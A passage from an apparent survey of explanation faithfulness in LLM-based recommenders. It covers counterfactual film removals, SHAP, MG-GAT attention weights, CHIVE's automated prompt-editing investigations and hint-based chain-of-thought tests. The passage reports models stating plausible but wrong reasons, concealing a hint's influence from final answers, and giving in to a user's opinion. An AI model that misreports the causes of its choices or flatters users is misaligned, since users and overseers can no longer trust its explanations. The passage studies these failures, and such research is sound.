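They define faithfulness as grounding in the model's decision logic, but their test for it checks whether the tone of the text matches the predicted rating. FIRE does well on this test, as expected, because its prompt includes the predicted attitude.

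Eighteen people also rated samples of the LLM's work from 1 to 5, with averages between 4.1 and 4.5. The ratings covered how well it had extracted needs and features and graded explanations, so they don't show whether the explanations identify what caused the predictions either. A direct test would remove the features named in an explanation from the input and run XGBoost again. If the prediction barely changed, the explanation would be wrong about the cause, however well it matched the review.

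### Removing films until the recommendation changes

Another method starts with that kind of removal. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, trained a conventional recommender on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings. They then removed films from a user's history until the top recommendation fell out of the top five. If $H$ is the history, $C$ the set of removed films and $i^*$ the original top film, they looked for a set such that

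$$i^*\notin \mathrm{Top}_5(H\setminus C).$$

They compared seven methods of choosing what to remove, and counted an attempt as a failure if it required more than 50 films.

| Method | How it chooses films | Success rate | Average films removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | Gradients, measured from realistic user histories | 100% | 12.3 |
| ACCENT | Estimated influence of each past film | 99% | 10.4 |
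| Cosine | Similarity to the recommended film | 96% | 16.2 |
| Jaccard | Similarity to the recommended film | 95% | 16.4 |
| LXR | A learned mask over the history | 93% | 15.9 |
| LIME-RS | A simple linear copy of the recommender | 84% | 18.5 |
| SHAP | Shares of the score | 76% | 20.8 |

SHAP came last, behind the two similarity methods, which use no information about how the recommender makes its decisions. This counts against reading a SHAP share as advice on what to change, although a different way of estimating the shares might have done better.

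Cahlik and colleagues criticise FIRE for relying on correlational measures of importance rather than causal interventions. This is slightly unfair to SHAP, which also compares scores with and without a feature. But a successful edit is easier to trust, because the researchers have run the recommender without certain films and seen the recommendation change. That result holds even if they chose the films by a crude method.

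There may be more than one such result. Removing *Solaris* and *Moon* might displace *Stalker*, and so might removing *Arrival* and *Her*. Both edits would be correct, but a user would probably draw different conclusions from each.

### Turning ten films into one sentence

Successful edits are usually too long to show to a user. Removing fewer than three films was enough in at most 7 per cent of successful cases, depending on the method. The researchers therefore gave an LLM up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 of the others in the history, and asked it to describe what had mattered. They gave only the films' years and genres, not their titles, to stop the LLM from drawing on its own knowledge of the films.

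They scored each description in two ways. Correctness is the share of removed films that fit the description. Informativeness subtracts the share of the remaining films that also fit:

$$\text{informativeness}=\text{share of removed films that fit}-\text{share of kept films that fit}.$$

A classifier decided what counted as a fit, and agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 test cases.

Average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 across the combinations of removal method and LLM. After the researchers trained the LLMs to prefer better descriptions, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. So even the best combination produced descriptions that fit only about half of the films they were supposed to summarise. Informativeness was between 0.07 and 0.18 before training and between 0.08 and 0.22 after it.

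The wording can go badly wrong. In one published example, the LLM wrote that a user had received a recommendation because they watched "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s". That description fitted 25 per cent of the films that had to be removed to change the result and 45 per cent of the films that stayed, for an informativeness of −0.20.

Training with the LIME-RS edits raised the correctness of one LLM's descriptions from 0.32 to 0.52, but the share that the evaluators' classifier accepted as well written fell from 86 to 59 per cent.

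The paper concludes that summaries can make counterfactual explanations more accessible without losing their causal grounding. These numbers support the claim about accessibility better than the claim about causal grounding. The researchers verified the effect of removing one set of films, but a sentence about 1980s comedies implies a claim about removing a different set. They could have tested that claim by removing every film that fitted the sentence and checking whether the recommendation changed, but the paper has no such experiment.

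The explanation also depends on what information the LLM is given. With only years and genres, the LLM could not have written that a user likes slow films or stories about lonely people, even if that was what the removed films had in common.

### Reading weights from inside the recommender

Both methods described so far change a recommender's inputs. In *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026) instead designed a recommender, MG-GAT, to have meaningful internal weights. They object that after-the-fact methods like SHAP can misrepresent what a model computed, and they cite large-scale evidence that such methods often get the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

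MG-GAT predicts the stars that Yelp users will give to restaurants. It links users to their friends, and it links restaurants that are near each other, share customers or categories, or seem alike. To represent a restaurant, it averages information from the linked restaurants, called neighbours, using attention weights that add up to 1.

Let $x_j$ be the attributes of the recommended restaurant and $x_k$ those of a neighbour. Each neighbour first gets a score

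$$\tilde e_k=r_{\text{self}}\cdot x_j+r_{\text{nb}}\cdot x_k,$$

where the two $r$ vectors say how much each attribute counts. The model shrinks negative scores and then converts the scores into weights $\alpha_k$, each proportional to the exponential of the score. If two neighbours score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can see how much outdoor seating, say, contributed to it.

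The system gives an LLM the most heavily weighted neighbours that the user has already rated highly, along with the attributes that contributed most. The LLM has to list the evidence it used, and the system rejects any text that cites anything else. This ties the text to the recommender much more closely than an ordinary prompt does.

The equations show limits to that connection. The first term of the score, $r_{\text{self}}\cdot x_j$, is the same for every neighbour. Raising both scores by 1, to 3 and 2, leaves the weights at 0.73 and 0.27, so this term affects the weights only when it pushes some scores past zero and not others. Yet the researchers include it when they rank attributes for the LLM. An attribute of the recommended restaurant could therefore top the list without changing any of the weights it is supposed to explain.

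The weights between restaurants are also the same for every user. A weight shows that one restaurant helped to shape MG-GAT's representation of another, but it would have done so even if a given user had never visited the first. The weight by itself therefore doesn't show that the system recommends the second restaurant because the user liked the first.

Other things also affect a predicted rating, including the restaurant's own attributes and a general adjustment for each user and restaurant. Leng and colleagues removed the neighbour weights to measure how much accuracy depends on them. The typical error in stars, calculated so that large misses count more, rose from 1.210 to 1.257 in Ontario and from 1.249 to 1.303 in Pennsylvania. The weights help, but the model predicts nearly as well without them. The researchers say they don't treat the weights as causal explanations.

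The published version, *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*, reports that MG-GAT had the lowest error of any system tested in both regions. In the working paper, the lowest errors, 1.130 and 1.217, came from a variant with extra nonlinear layers, whose attribute contributions can't be read off. The version whose contributions can be read off did about as well as the best competitor, which had errors of 1.203 and 1.250.

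A simpler recommender makes the weights easier to interpret. *xLightGCN* (2026) identifies the users who most influenced an individual recommendation by LightGCN, a popular network that passes information between linked users and items using only linear operations. This linearity makes it much easier to trace a score back to the users whose data contributed to it. Someone would still have to explain what those users have in common, since the person receiving the recommendation wouldn't know them.

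### What users made of the weights

Leng and colleagues recruited 1,900 people and kept the 1,363 who passed their attention checks. Each participant saw a restaurant that MG-GAT had recommended, plus two that the imagined diner had liked before, and answered on behalf of their closest friend. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw one based on similar items, friends' preferences, SHAP or MG-GAT's weights.

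People who saw the MG-GAT explanation gave the highest ratings for the restaurant's relevance (5.82 out of 7) and for interest in future recommendations (5.24). The MG-GAT explanation also scored higher than the SHAP explanation on trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction. The differences in transparency, effectiveness and efficiency were not statistically significant.

The SHAP explanation described a different model from the one that made the recommendation. The researchers trained another rating predictor on restaurant attributes and calculated SHAP values for that. Yet in the transparency result, participants found this explanation about as helpful for understanding what the recommendation was based on as the one drawn from the recommender itself.

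The higher ratings for trust and persuasiveness may also be partly due to how the system selected its text. It wrote several candidates, and LLM critics scored each for trust, persuasiveness and four other qualities. The researchers had weighted each quality by how well it predicted engagement in a pilot study. The SHAP text went through no such selection. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment compares whole explanation strategies and can't isolate the effect of one component.

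This selection is expensive. In the supplement to the published version, Leng and colleagues give the number of LLM calls for one recommendation as

$$1+KP+E+KE,$$

for $K$ neighbours, $P$ plans and $E$ candidate explanations. With three neighbours and five of each, that is 36 calls. A fixed template could state the same evidence with no calls at all, and couldn't move an attribute to the wrong restaurant. But automated checks rated the LLM's text much higher for coherence, 4.33 against 2.39 for human-written templates, and higher for fluency, 4.00 against 2.83.

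### Consistent with the data or with the recommender

The LLM sometimes assigns attributes to the wrong restaurant. Three annotators found that 24.24 per cent of the explanations GPT-4o gave in response to an ordinary prompt contained something that the supplied facts contradicted or didn't support. With MG-GAT's evidence and the extra checks, this fell to 9.8 per cent in an audit of 102 restaurants.

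This is a worthwhile improvement because a false claim about outdoor seating could mislead a diner. But the annotators compared each explanation with the facts in the prompt, so an explanation could pass by correctly describing the restaurant's terrace even if the terrace had no effect on the recommendation.

The word "faithful" often covers both kinds of agreement. Sani and colleagues separate them by calling PRAG faithful to the data and FIRE faithful to the model. PRAG might mention a leaky shower because past guests complained about one. Those complaints support the statement as a description of the hotel, but the shower may have had no effect on the recommendation.

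The same applies to any system that separates choosing from explaining and gives the LLM only the user's history and the chosen item. DRE, which Leng and colleagues count among the LLM explainers for black-box recommenders, uses an LLM to reason about how a user's history connects to the recommended item. For *Stalker*, it could find the slow science fiction in the history and describe the film correctly. Swapping in a recommender that always picks the first film on the list would leave the LLM's prompt unchanged, so the explanation would stay the same, and a high score for consistency with the data would not show that the recommender had changed.

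Giving the LLM information from the recommender helps only if the LLM uses it. XRec, by Ma and colleagues, feeds signals from patterns of user behaviour into the LLM that writes the explanation. *Revisiting XRec* confirmed most of the original claims but couldn't fully reproduce the improvement reported for injecting those signals into every attention layer. If an explanation is just as good without the recommender's signals, its quality isn't evidence that it describes the recommender.

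Lei and colleagues go further with RecExplainer, which trains an LLM to copy a separate recommender's predictions and interpret its embeddings. The hybrid alignment version puts both film titles and embeddings in the prompt, because an embedding loses some of the viewing history.

Most of their tests measure agreement on outputs, such as whether the recommender's choice appears among the LLM's top five, so they can't show that the two systems choose for the same reasons. They also ask the LLM to recover the viewing history from the embedding, and count the share of films it names exactly. This test examines the recommender's internals more directly, but it only measures what information the embedding contains. The recommender might store that a user watched *Her* and give it no weight when scoring *Stalker*.

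For some of the embedding tasks, GPT-4 wrote a summary of each user's preferences from the titles in their history, and the LLM learned to produce that summary from the recommender's embedding of the user. The recommender may have organised its users quite differently from how GPT-4 described them.

### When the LLM is the recommender

SHAP needs only a score under different inputs, so in principle it works on an LLM. The two features in the worked case need four runs. An exact calculation for $n$ features needs $2^n$ runs, so explaining one recommendation from a history of 20 films would take 1,048,576 prompts. XGBoost's trees allow a quicker calculation, but an LLM has no comparable structure. A developer could instead estimate the shares from a random sample of orders, but a hundred orders of 20 films would still take about 2,000 runs, far too many to do while a user waits.

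Grouping the films reduces the number of runs needed, to only 32 for five groups. But the developer has to choose the groups beforehand, which limits the possible explanations. If the groups are genres, the calculation can't show that the model picked *Stalker* because the user likes stories about lonely people.

Long histories are also repetitive. If ten slow films all contribute to a recommendation of *Stalker*, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the ten together decide the choice. SHAP would give each film a small share of the credit, and a counterfactual edit would have to remove many of them. The conventional film recommender already needed edits of ten or more films on average.

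Deleting a title from a prompt removes evidence about taste, but it also shortens the text and moves every later title forward. Since LLM recommendations can depend heavily on the order of the candidates, the developer can't assume that the order of the history has no effect. Replacing *Solaris* with another film keeps the layout, but the developer then has to decide which film is neutral. The practical solution is to try several replacements and see whether the result holds.

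Many commercial models don't provide the probability of each title, so a developer may have to estimate it by asking repeatedly. For a true probability of 0.5, an estimate from 100 replies has a standard error of 0.05. If a film shifted the probability by that much, the shift would be hard to detect without many more replies, and each prompt needs its own set of replies.

Even a perfect calculation measures only the effects of what the developer varies. If the model favours *Stalker* because critics praised it throughout the training text, that preference will be counted in the starting score, not in the share of any film in the history. A developer who suspects that list order affects the recommendations can shuffle the candidates a few dozen times and measure the effect. This takes much less computation than a full attribution and is probably more useful.

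Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In the film example, they could run the prompt once with *Stalker* at the top of the list and once with it at the bottom, then copy one layer's internal values from the second run into the first. If this lowered the probability of *Stalker*, those values would carry some of the effect of list order.

Such a measurement identifies where an influence passes through the model, provided that the researchers already know which influence to look for. Otherwise, they have a set of numbers that affects the recommendation, but they don't know what the numbers represent. They could ask an LLM to describe them, for example as "slow, thoughtful science fiction", but that description would be a new claim. To test it, they would have to change the pace of the films in the viewing history while keeping the genre the same, and check whether the recommendation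 changed along with the numbers.

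## Tests of whether the stated reason drives the choice

A developer who wants to know whether taste or list order produced the recommendation of *Stalker* can change one of them and run the model again. This counterfactual test does not require access to the model's internal values.

The model's stated reason for picking *Stalker* is that the user likes slow, thoughtful science fiction. The evidence for that taste is the viewing history, so the developer deletes *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her* from the prompt and counts how often the model still picks *Stalker*. In a separate test, the developer restores the history and moves *Stalker* from first to last in the candidate list. The counts below are invented.

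| Prompt | Picks of *Stalker* in 30 runs | Change | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 (80%) | | |
| Viewing history deleted | 23 (77%) | −3 points | ±21 points |
| *Stalker* moved to last place | 6 (20%) | −60 points | ±20 points |

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares before and after an edit, and $n$ is the number of runs of each prompt, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

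The fall of 60 points is three times its margin of error, so list position almost certainly affects the choice. The true effect of deleting the history could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 18, so 30 runs can't rule out a moderate influence of taste. They do show that deleting the history has a much smaller effect than moving the film. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 520 runs of each prompt.

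The margin accounts only for random variation between runs of these prompts, and the result may differ for another user or another five films. If the software always picks the most likely token, the runs will normally all give the same answer, so 30 runs are no more informative than one. The developer then has to read the probabilities or vary something else, such as the order of the other four films.

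Testing one reason at a time can miss both reasons when either is enough to produce the choice. Suppose a model recommends *Stalker* whenever the user's history shows a taste for slow science fiction, and also whenever the film is first in the list. If both are true, deleting the history doesn't change the recommendation, and neither does moving the film down the list. Someone running only these two tests would conclude that neither reason matters, although the model would stop recommending the film if both were changed at once.

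The developer can guard against this by testing both changes together. Suppose the model never picks *Stalker* when the history is deleted and the film is listed last. The history then accounts for six picks in 30 when the film is last, but only one in 30 when it is first. Taste did have some influence, but the film's place at the top of the list had hidden it.

### Finding causes in real conversations

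The developer in this example already suspected list order, but a system called CHIVE, built by Karvonen and colleagues, looks for causes nobody has named in advance. They evaluated it on 4,714 prompts, about nine in ten of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the answers, rates how unexpected the behaviours in them are from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 per cent of the answers. For each behaviour it keeps, it writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single answer shows that behaviour.

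An agent running on the same Claude model then investigates by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, it collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to each one. The question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the counts are comparable. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations whose scores average at least 8 out of 10.

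In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it appeared in one. The rest of the script made no difference, because the model made the mistake 93 per cent of the time when it was shown only the function. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers did lowered the rate only to 73 per cent.

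Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results and don't assume that the agent's explanations are right. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they discard the results in between.

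With 30 answers on each side, the margin of error can be as large as 25 points. A measured change of 50 points is very unlikely to be chance, but if the measured change is 15, the real effect could be more than 30. The researchers reduce this risk by running the edits again and dropping the roughly 10 per cent of claims that fail the second time. They also drop vague causes and edits that changed several things at once, which leaves 1,294 of the 4,433 claims for Gemma. The final set therefore favours behaviours with one clear cause.

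### A show picked for its place in the list

In an investigation very similar to the film example, they asked Qwen3 8B, a small model that writes reasoning text before it answers, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning text gave the show's fame as the reason: "*Phineas and Ferb* was a big hit, so that's a good one." The show was first in the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

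A model choosing two of the 14 shows at random would also pick any given show about 4 times in 30. So *Phineas and Ferb* did no better than chance when listed last, although it was just as famous. Fame may still have had some effect, if it partly offset a disadvantage of being last, but it can't have been the main reason the model picked the show 30 times out of 30.

The stated reason was true of the show and would satisfy most readers. The model wrote it before the choice, so putting the reason first didn't prevent the problem. Karvonen and colleagues offer this as an illustration from one small model, so it can't show how often this happens.

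In the other illustration, the reasoning text left out a cause instead of naming the wrong one. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator", and the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers. 27 of the 30 reasoning texts didn't mention how the model would portray him. Replacing his name with a fictional one cut the peace-seeking portrayal to 3 of 30 answers.

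### Predicting the result without running the edit

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal values help predict what an edit will do. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about those values. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the recognisable features that are active at each point in the text. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five requests to one of the tools.

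None of the tools improved accuracy. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (0.654, down from 0.793).

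The tools often identified both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the autoencoder's descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims. In the film example, a tool might detect both "science fiction" and "first in the list" without showing which one determined the choice. The researchers didn't let the predictors change the model's internal values because that would be close to running the experiment itself.

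Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions of this kind and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000. Both improved substantially on new questions and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. The study found no sign of privileged access, so the models may have learned this from the examples alone.

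The training also carried over to a test it hadn't covered. The researchers showed the models posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, followed by the user's opinion, and asked each model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the small model answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The large model never answered yes before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in none of the others.

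A recommender needs to give reasons in its own words, and training for that was less successful. When the researchers trained the small model to write full explanations, it cited the user's opinion as an influence in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82 per cent of those where it hadn't. The model had learned to report being influenced, but not to distinguish the cases where it had been.

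### Planted hints

Questions about a user's opinion belong to an older kind of test, in which researchers introduce an influence on the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text to a prompt to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their reasoning text didn't mention the addition.

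In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to models trained for long reasoning, using hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." The models switched to the hinted answer significantly more often than to other answers, and often did not mention the hint in their reasoning.

Later studies separate the reasoning text from the final answer that a user reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often five open-weight models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and how often they did so in their answers.

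| Model | Hint acknowledged in reasoning text | Hint acknowledged in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning text in 55.4 per cent of cases, and not at all in 11.8 per cent. A user who saw only the final answers would therefore have seen no acknowledgement in about two-thirds of cases. If recommenders behave the same way, a shop that shows customers only a short rationale may be hiding more informative reasoning text.

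A model's reasoning text can acknowledge a hint without showing whether the hint changed the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the reasoning text and predict whether the answer would change without the hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts in *Lie to Me*, but on one set of logic problems in the Hase and Potts study, its reasoning let the second model identify only 12 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

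The studies used different questions and hints, but a published example suggests another reason for the gap. A woman had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the user thought this was acceptable. The model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion, then described eating the doughnut as a minor offence and agreed with the user. It left out what a reader needs to know, which is that the model would have given the opposite verdict without the user's opinion. A rationale could likewise mention a film's "staff pick" label without disclosing that the label changed the recommendation.

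Hint tests also become less useful as models stop following hints. Anthropic has given this as a reason the tests no longer work on its newer models, although a post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, disputes it. The post describes an informal project in which an automated system ran experiments that a person had designed. In the study by Hase and Potts, one set of hints still changed 35 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions.

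Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete reasoning text also applies to hints, as long as the text names another cause that mattered. Removing that cause would show whether it mattered.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. If "because you like slow science fiction" is a good explanation, someone who reads it should be better at guessing what the model would recommend to a user with a different history. This test doesn't require planting anything in the model's input.

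Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how that model would answer for a profile that differed in one or two details.

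If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the researchers' measure is

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

Explanations that raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent remove 9 of the 30 points of error, which is a gain of 30 per cent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

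Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men to spare the four women.

The gains are good evidence that explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the information comes from the model's own process. When a different model explained the same answers, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could also work out.

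Karvonen and colleagues asked the same question. They gave explanations from their two Qwen models to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and the predictors did no better than with the conversation alone. Explanations produced after training helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because these explanations named specific causes with confidence and were often wrong.

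| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | Yes-or-no judgements from short profiles | Unexpected behaviour in answers to open-ended prompts |
| What changed in the input | One or two details, taken from real records | Something the investigating agent suspected of causing the behaviour |
| Effect of untrained explanations | 3.8 to 10.8 points more accurate | No improvement |

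Both results could be right. In the first study, the possible causes were about a dozen named details, so a model that cited one of them had a fair chance of being right. CHIVE deliberately selected behaviour that was hard to account for, so one would expect explanations to fail there. The two studies also used explanations from different models, though Mayne and colleagues found gains for small Qwen models too.

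Picking one film from a list of five, using a viewing history, looks more like the judgements in the first study. That study is therefore the better guide to whether a rationale would help someone predict the effect of replacing *Solaris* with a comedy. But it changed only the details in the profiles, not how the prompt presented them, so it would not have detected an influence like list order. CHIVE did detect such an influence, which makes it more relevant to whether the model picked *Stalker* because it was listed first.

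### Training models to give reasons that predict their answers

Hase and Potts trained models directly for simulatability. They put a hint in a question, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and then got its answer without the hint. A second model tried to predict that answer from the reasoning. If it failed, the trained model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction succeeded, in up to ten attempts. Training then made reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely and reasoning that didn't less likely.

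They scored the result with a measure that combines the share of influenced answers detected, $r$, and the rate of false alarms, $f$:

$$\sqrt{r\,(1-f)}.$$

GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the logic problems, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent. False alarms were below 3 per cent, so the model had not simply learned to blame the hint every time. The small Qwen model that Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain itself had learned only that. In the doughnut case, the trained model reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective".

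The model still gave in to the user, because its training rewarded it only for disclosing the user's influence. A recommender trained this way might disclose that it picked *Stalker* because the film was first in the list, and still keep choosing films that way. That disclosure would be useful to a developer, but a customer might reasonably expect the problem to be fixed.

The gains shrank when the changes to the input were less predictable. Hase and Potts also had an LLM write related questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training on these improved prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning text. Training on hints didn't improve results on the related questions, or vice versa.

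Hints against an answer were also difficult. Qwen3 235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints that favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints that marked one as wrong. Recommendations often depend on negative evidence. A model may choose *Stalker* mainly because the user gave *Heat* one star, and the training would do little to make it disclose that.

### How much list position and popularity matter

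Bito and colleagues went beyond overall agreement between shuffled rankings and measured how the list positions of two items affect which one a model ranks higher. They divided each list of 25 films or books into regions, such as start, middle and end, and calculated the share of rankings in which one item was placed above the other for each combination of regions. The gap between the highest and lowest shares averaged 39 to 54 percentage points across three models and two datasets. This probably overstates the effect of list order. Three regions give nine combinations, so with 20 shuffles each share rests on about two rankings, and the gap between the highest and lowest of such noisy shares will tend to be large.

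*Ranked by Position* (2026) isolated the effect of a film's position by moving one film through every place in the list while keeping the other candidates the same. For films that weren't relevant to the user, the average rank varied by 3.09 places between the best and worst positions. Films ranked best when listed just before the middle and worse when listed at the very start or near the end. For a recommender designed to ignore list order, the range was 0.06 places.

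Developers can remove most of the influence of list order. Bito and his co-authors found that averaging three shuffled rankings raised Kendall's τ from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80. Choosing one item at a time and reshuffling the rest raised it to 0.76–0.83, but took 25 runs for each list. *Reasoning to Rank* describes a recommender that scores each candidate separately, so the order of the list can't affect the scores and a rationale doesn't need to mention it.

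The influence of popularity is harder to measure, because a famous film may also be a good recommendation. Quiz questions avoid this problem because they have a correct answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose popular options over correct but less popular ones. The paper uses Wikipedia to measure popularity, and this measure correlated fairly well with how familiar the options were to the 22 models tested (average rank correlation 0.70).

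*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) finds popularity bias in recommendation too, by comparing the shares of less common items among correct and incorrect predictions. This comparison shows that models have more trouble with obscure items, which isn't quite the same as preferring popular ones. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent work in which LLM recommenders showed less popularity bias than traditional systems, and careful prompting reduced it further.

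The same paper warns that popularity can also distort explanations. Popular films influence a recommender more during training, so ACCENT, one of the methods for finding which past films to remove, tends to select them. An explanation could then cite a blockbuster that the user barely remembers.

A developer can move *Stalker* down the list but can't make it less famous, because part of what makes it famous to the model is in the training text. According to *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements of popularity follow how often something appeared in that text more closely than they follow its popularity on Wikipedia. As the Woodrow Wilson experiment suggests, the developer could instead give *Stalker* an invented title, keep its description accurate and see whether the model still recommends it.

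There is little direct evidence on whether rationales mention the influence of popularity or list position. Bito and his co-authors studied rankings that came without rationales. In the *Phineas and Ferb* case, the model mentioned popularity when list position was the main cause, so even a rationale that cites popularity may be wrong. A developer could test this for list position by reversing the candidate list for a thousand users, collecting the cases where the recommendation changed, and counting how many of the original rationales mentioned the order.

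### Objections to editing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit LLMs, partly because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after an edit may be due to chance. Repeating each prompt and comparing rates largely solves this problem. Mayne and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect predictor could do given the randomness in two models' answers. The highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved gains of only 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so most of the shortfall must have come from something other than randomness.

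Models can also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so deleting the history might change the recommendation only because the prompt looks different. The developer can check for this by making edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding a blank line, and comparing how much the recommendation changes. CHIVE's repeat runs serve a similar purpose, because a second agent makes each edit from a description instead of copying the exact text. If a comma does change the recommendation, it is one of the causes, even if readers wouldn't want a rationale to mention it.

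A test of list order needs its own control. Moving *Stalker* from first to last place moves every other film up and puts *Heat* first. The model may then pick *Stalker* less often because it is last or because *Heat* is now first. Swapping *Stalker* with each of the other films in turn would help separate these two effects.

Their objection to removing information is harder to answer. An LLM may fill the gap from its own knowledge, and some models still detect a text's sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation, since the model didn't need the words it cited. But the model may have used those words when they were present and switched to something else only after they were removed. Without a viewing history, it might recommend *Stalker* because critics admire it, even if that played no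 part before. Replacing the history with four films about car chases is a better test than deleting it, because the model then has evidence for a different choice. If it still recommends *Stalker* as often as before, the user's taste is unlikely to have been the main cause.

They also worry that artificial inputs may provoke refusals or contain patterns that a model can exploit. This applies mainly to text written by an LLM for the test. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their altered profiles from real records, and a film service could similarly use other users' histories. The objection is weakest for tests of list order, because the candidates have no natural order and a shuffled list is as realistic as the original.

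## What each prompting technique makes visible and what it leaves unknown

Whoever writes a recommender's prompt decides when the model gives its reason, what information it has at that point and what the reason must mention. *Towards Next-Generation LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides explanation methods into those that explain before the recommendation and those that explain after it. The information available also matters, because a model that has the user's full history can choose on grounds that its stated reason leaves out.

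### Asking for a reason after the choice

The simplest technique gives the model the outcome and asks for a reason:

> This user has watched *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her*. We recommended *Stalker*. Explain why in one sentence.

A reader can check whether the sentence cites films the user has really seen and whether it describes *Stalker* correctly.

Prompts used in practice often contain no question about what caused the recommendation. The template in *Shielded RecRL* (2026), a book recommender, contains the user's reading history and the book's description, with instructions to highlight the book's appealing aspects in 30 to 45 words. It ends with a request to explain "why this user would enjoy this book recommendation". The template includes no information about why the recommender ranked the book first, and an LLM could follow the instructions perfectly without it.

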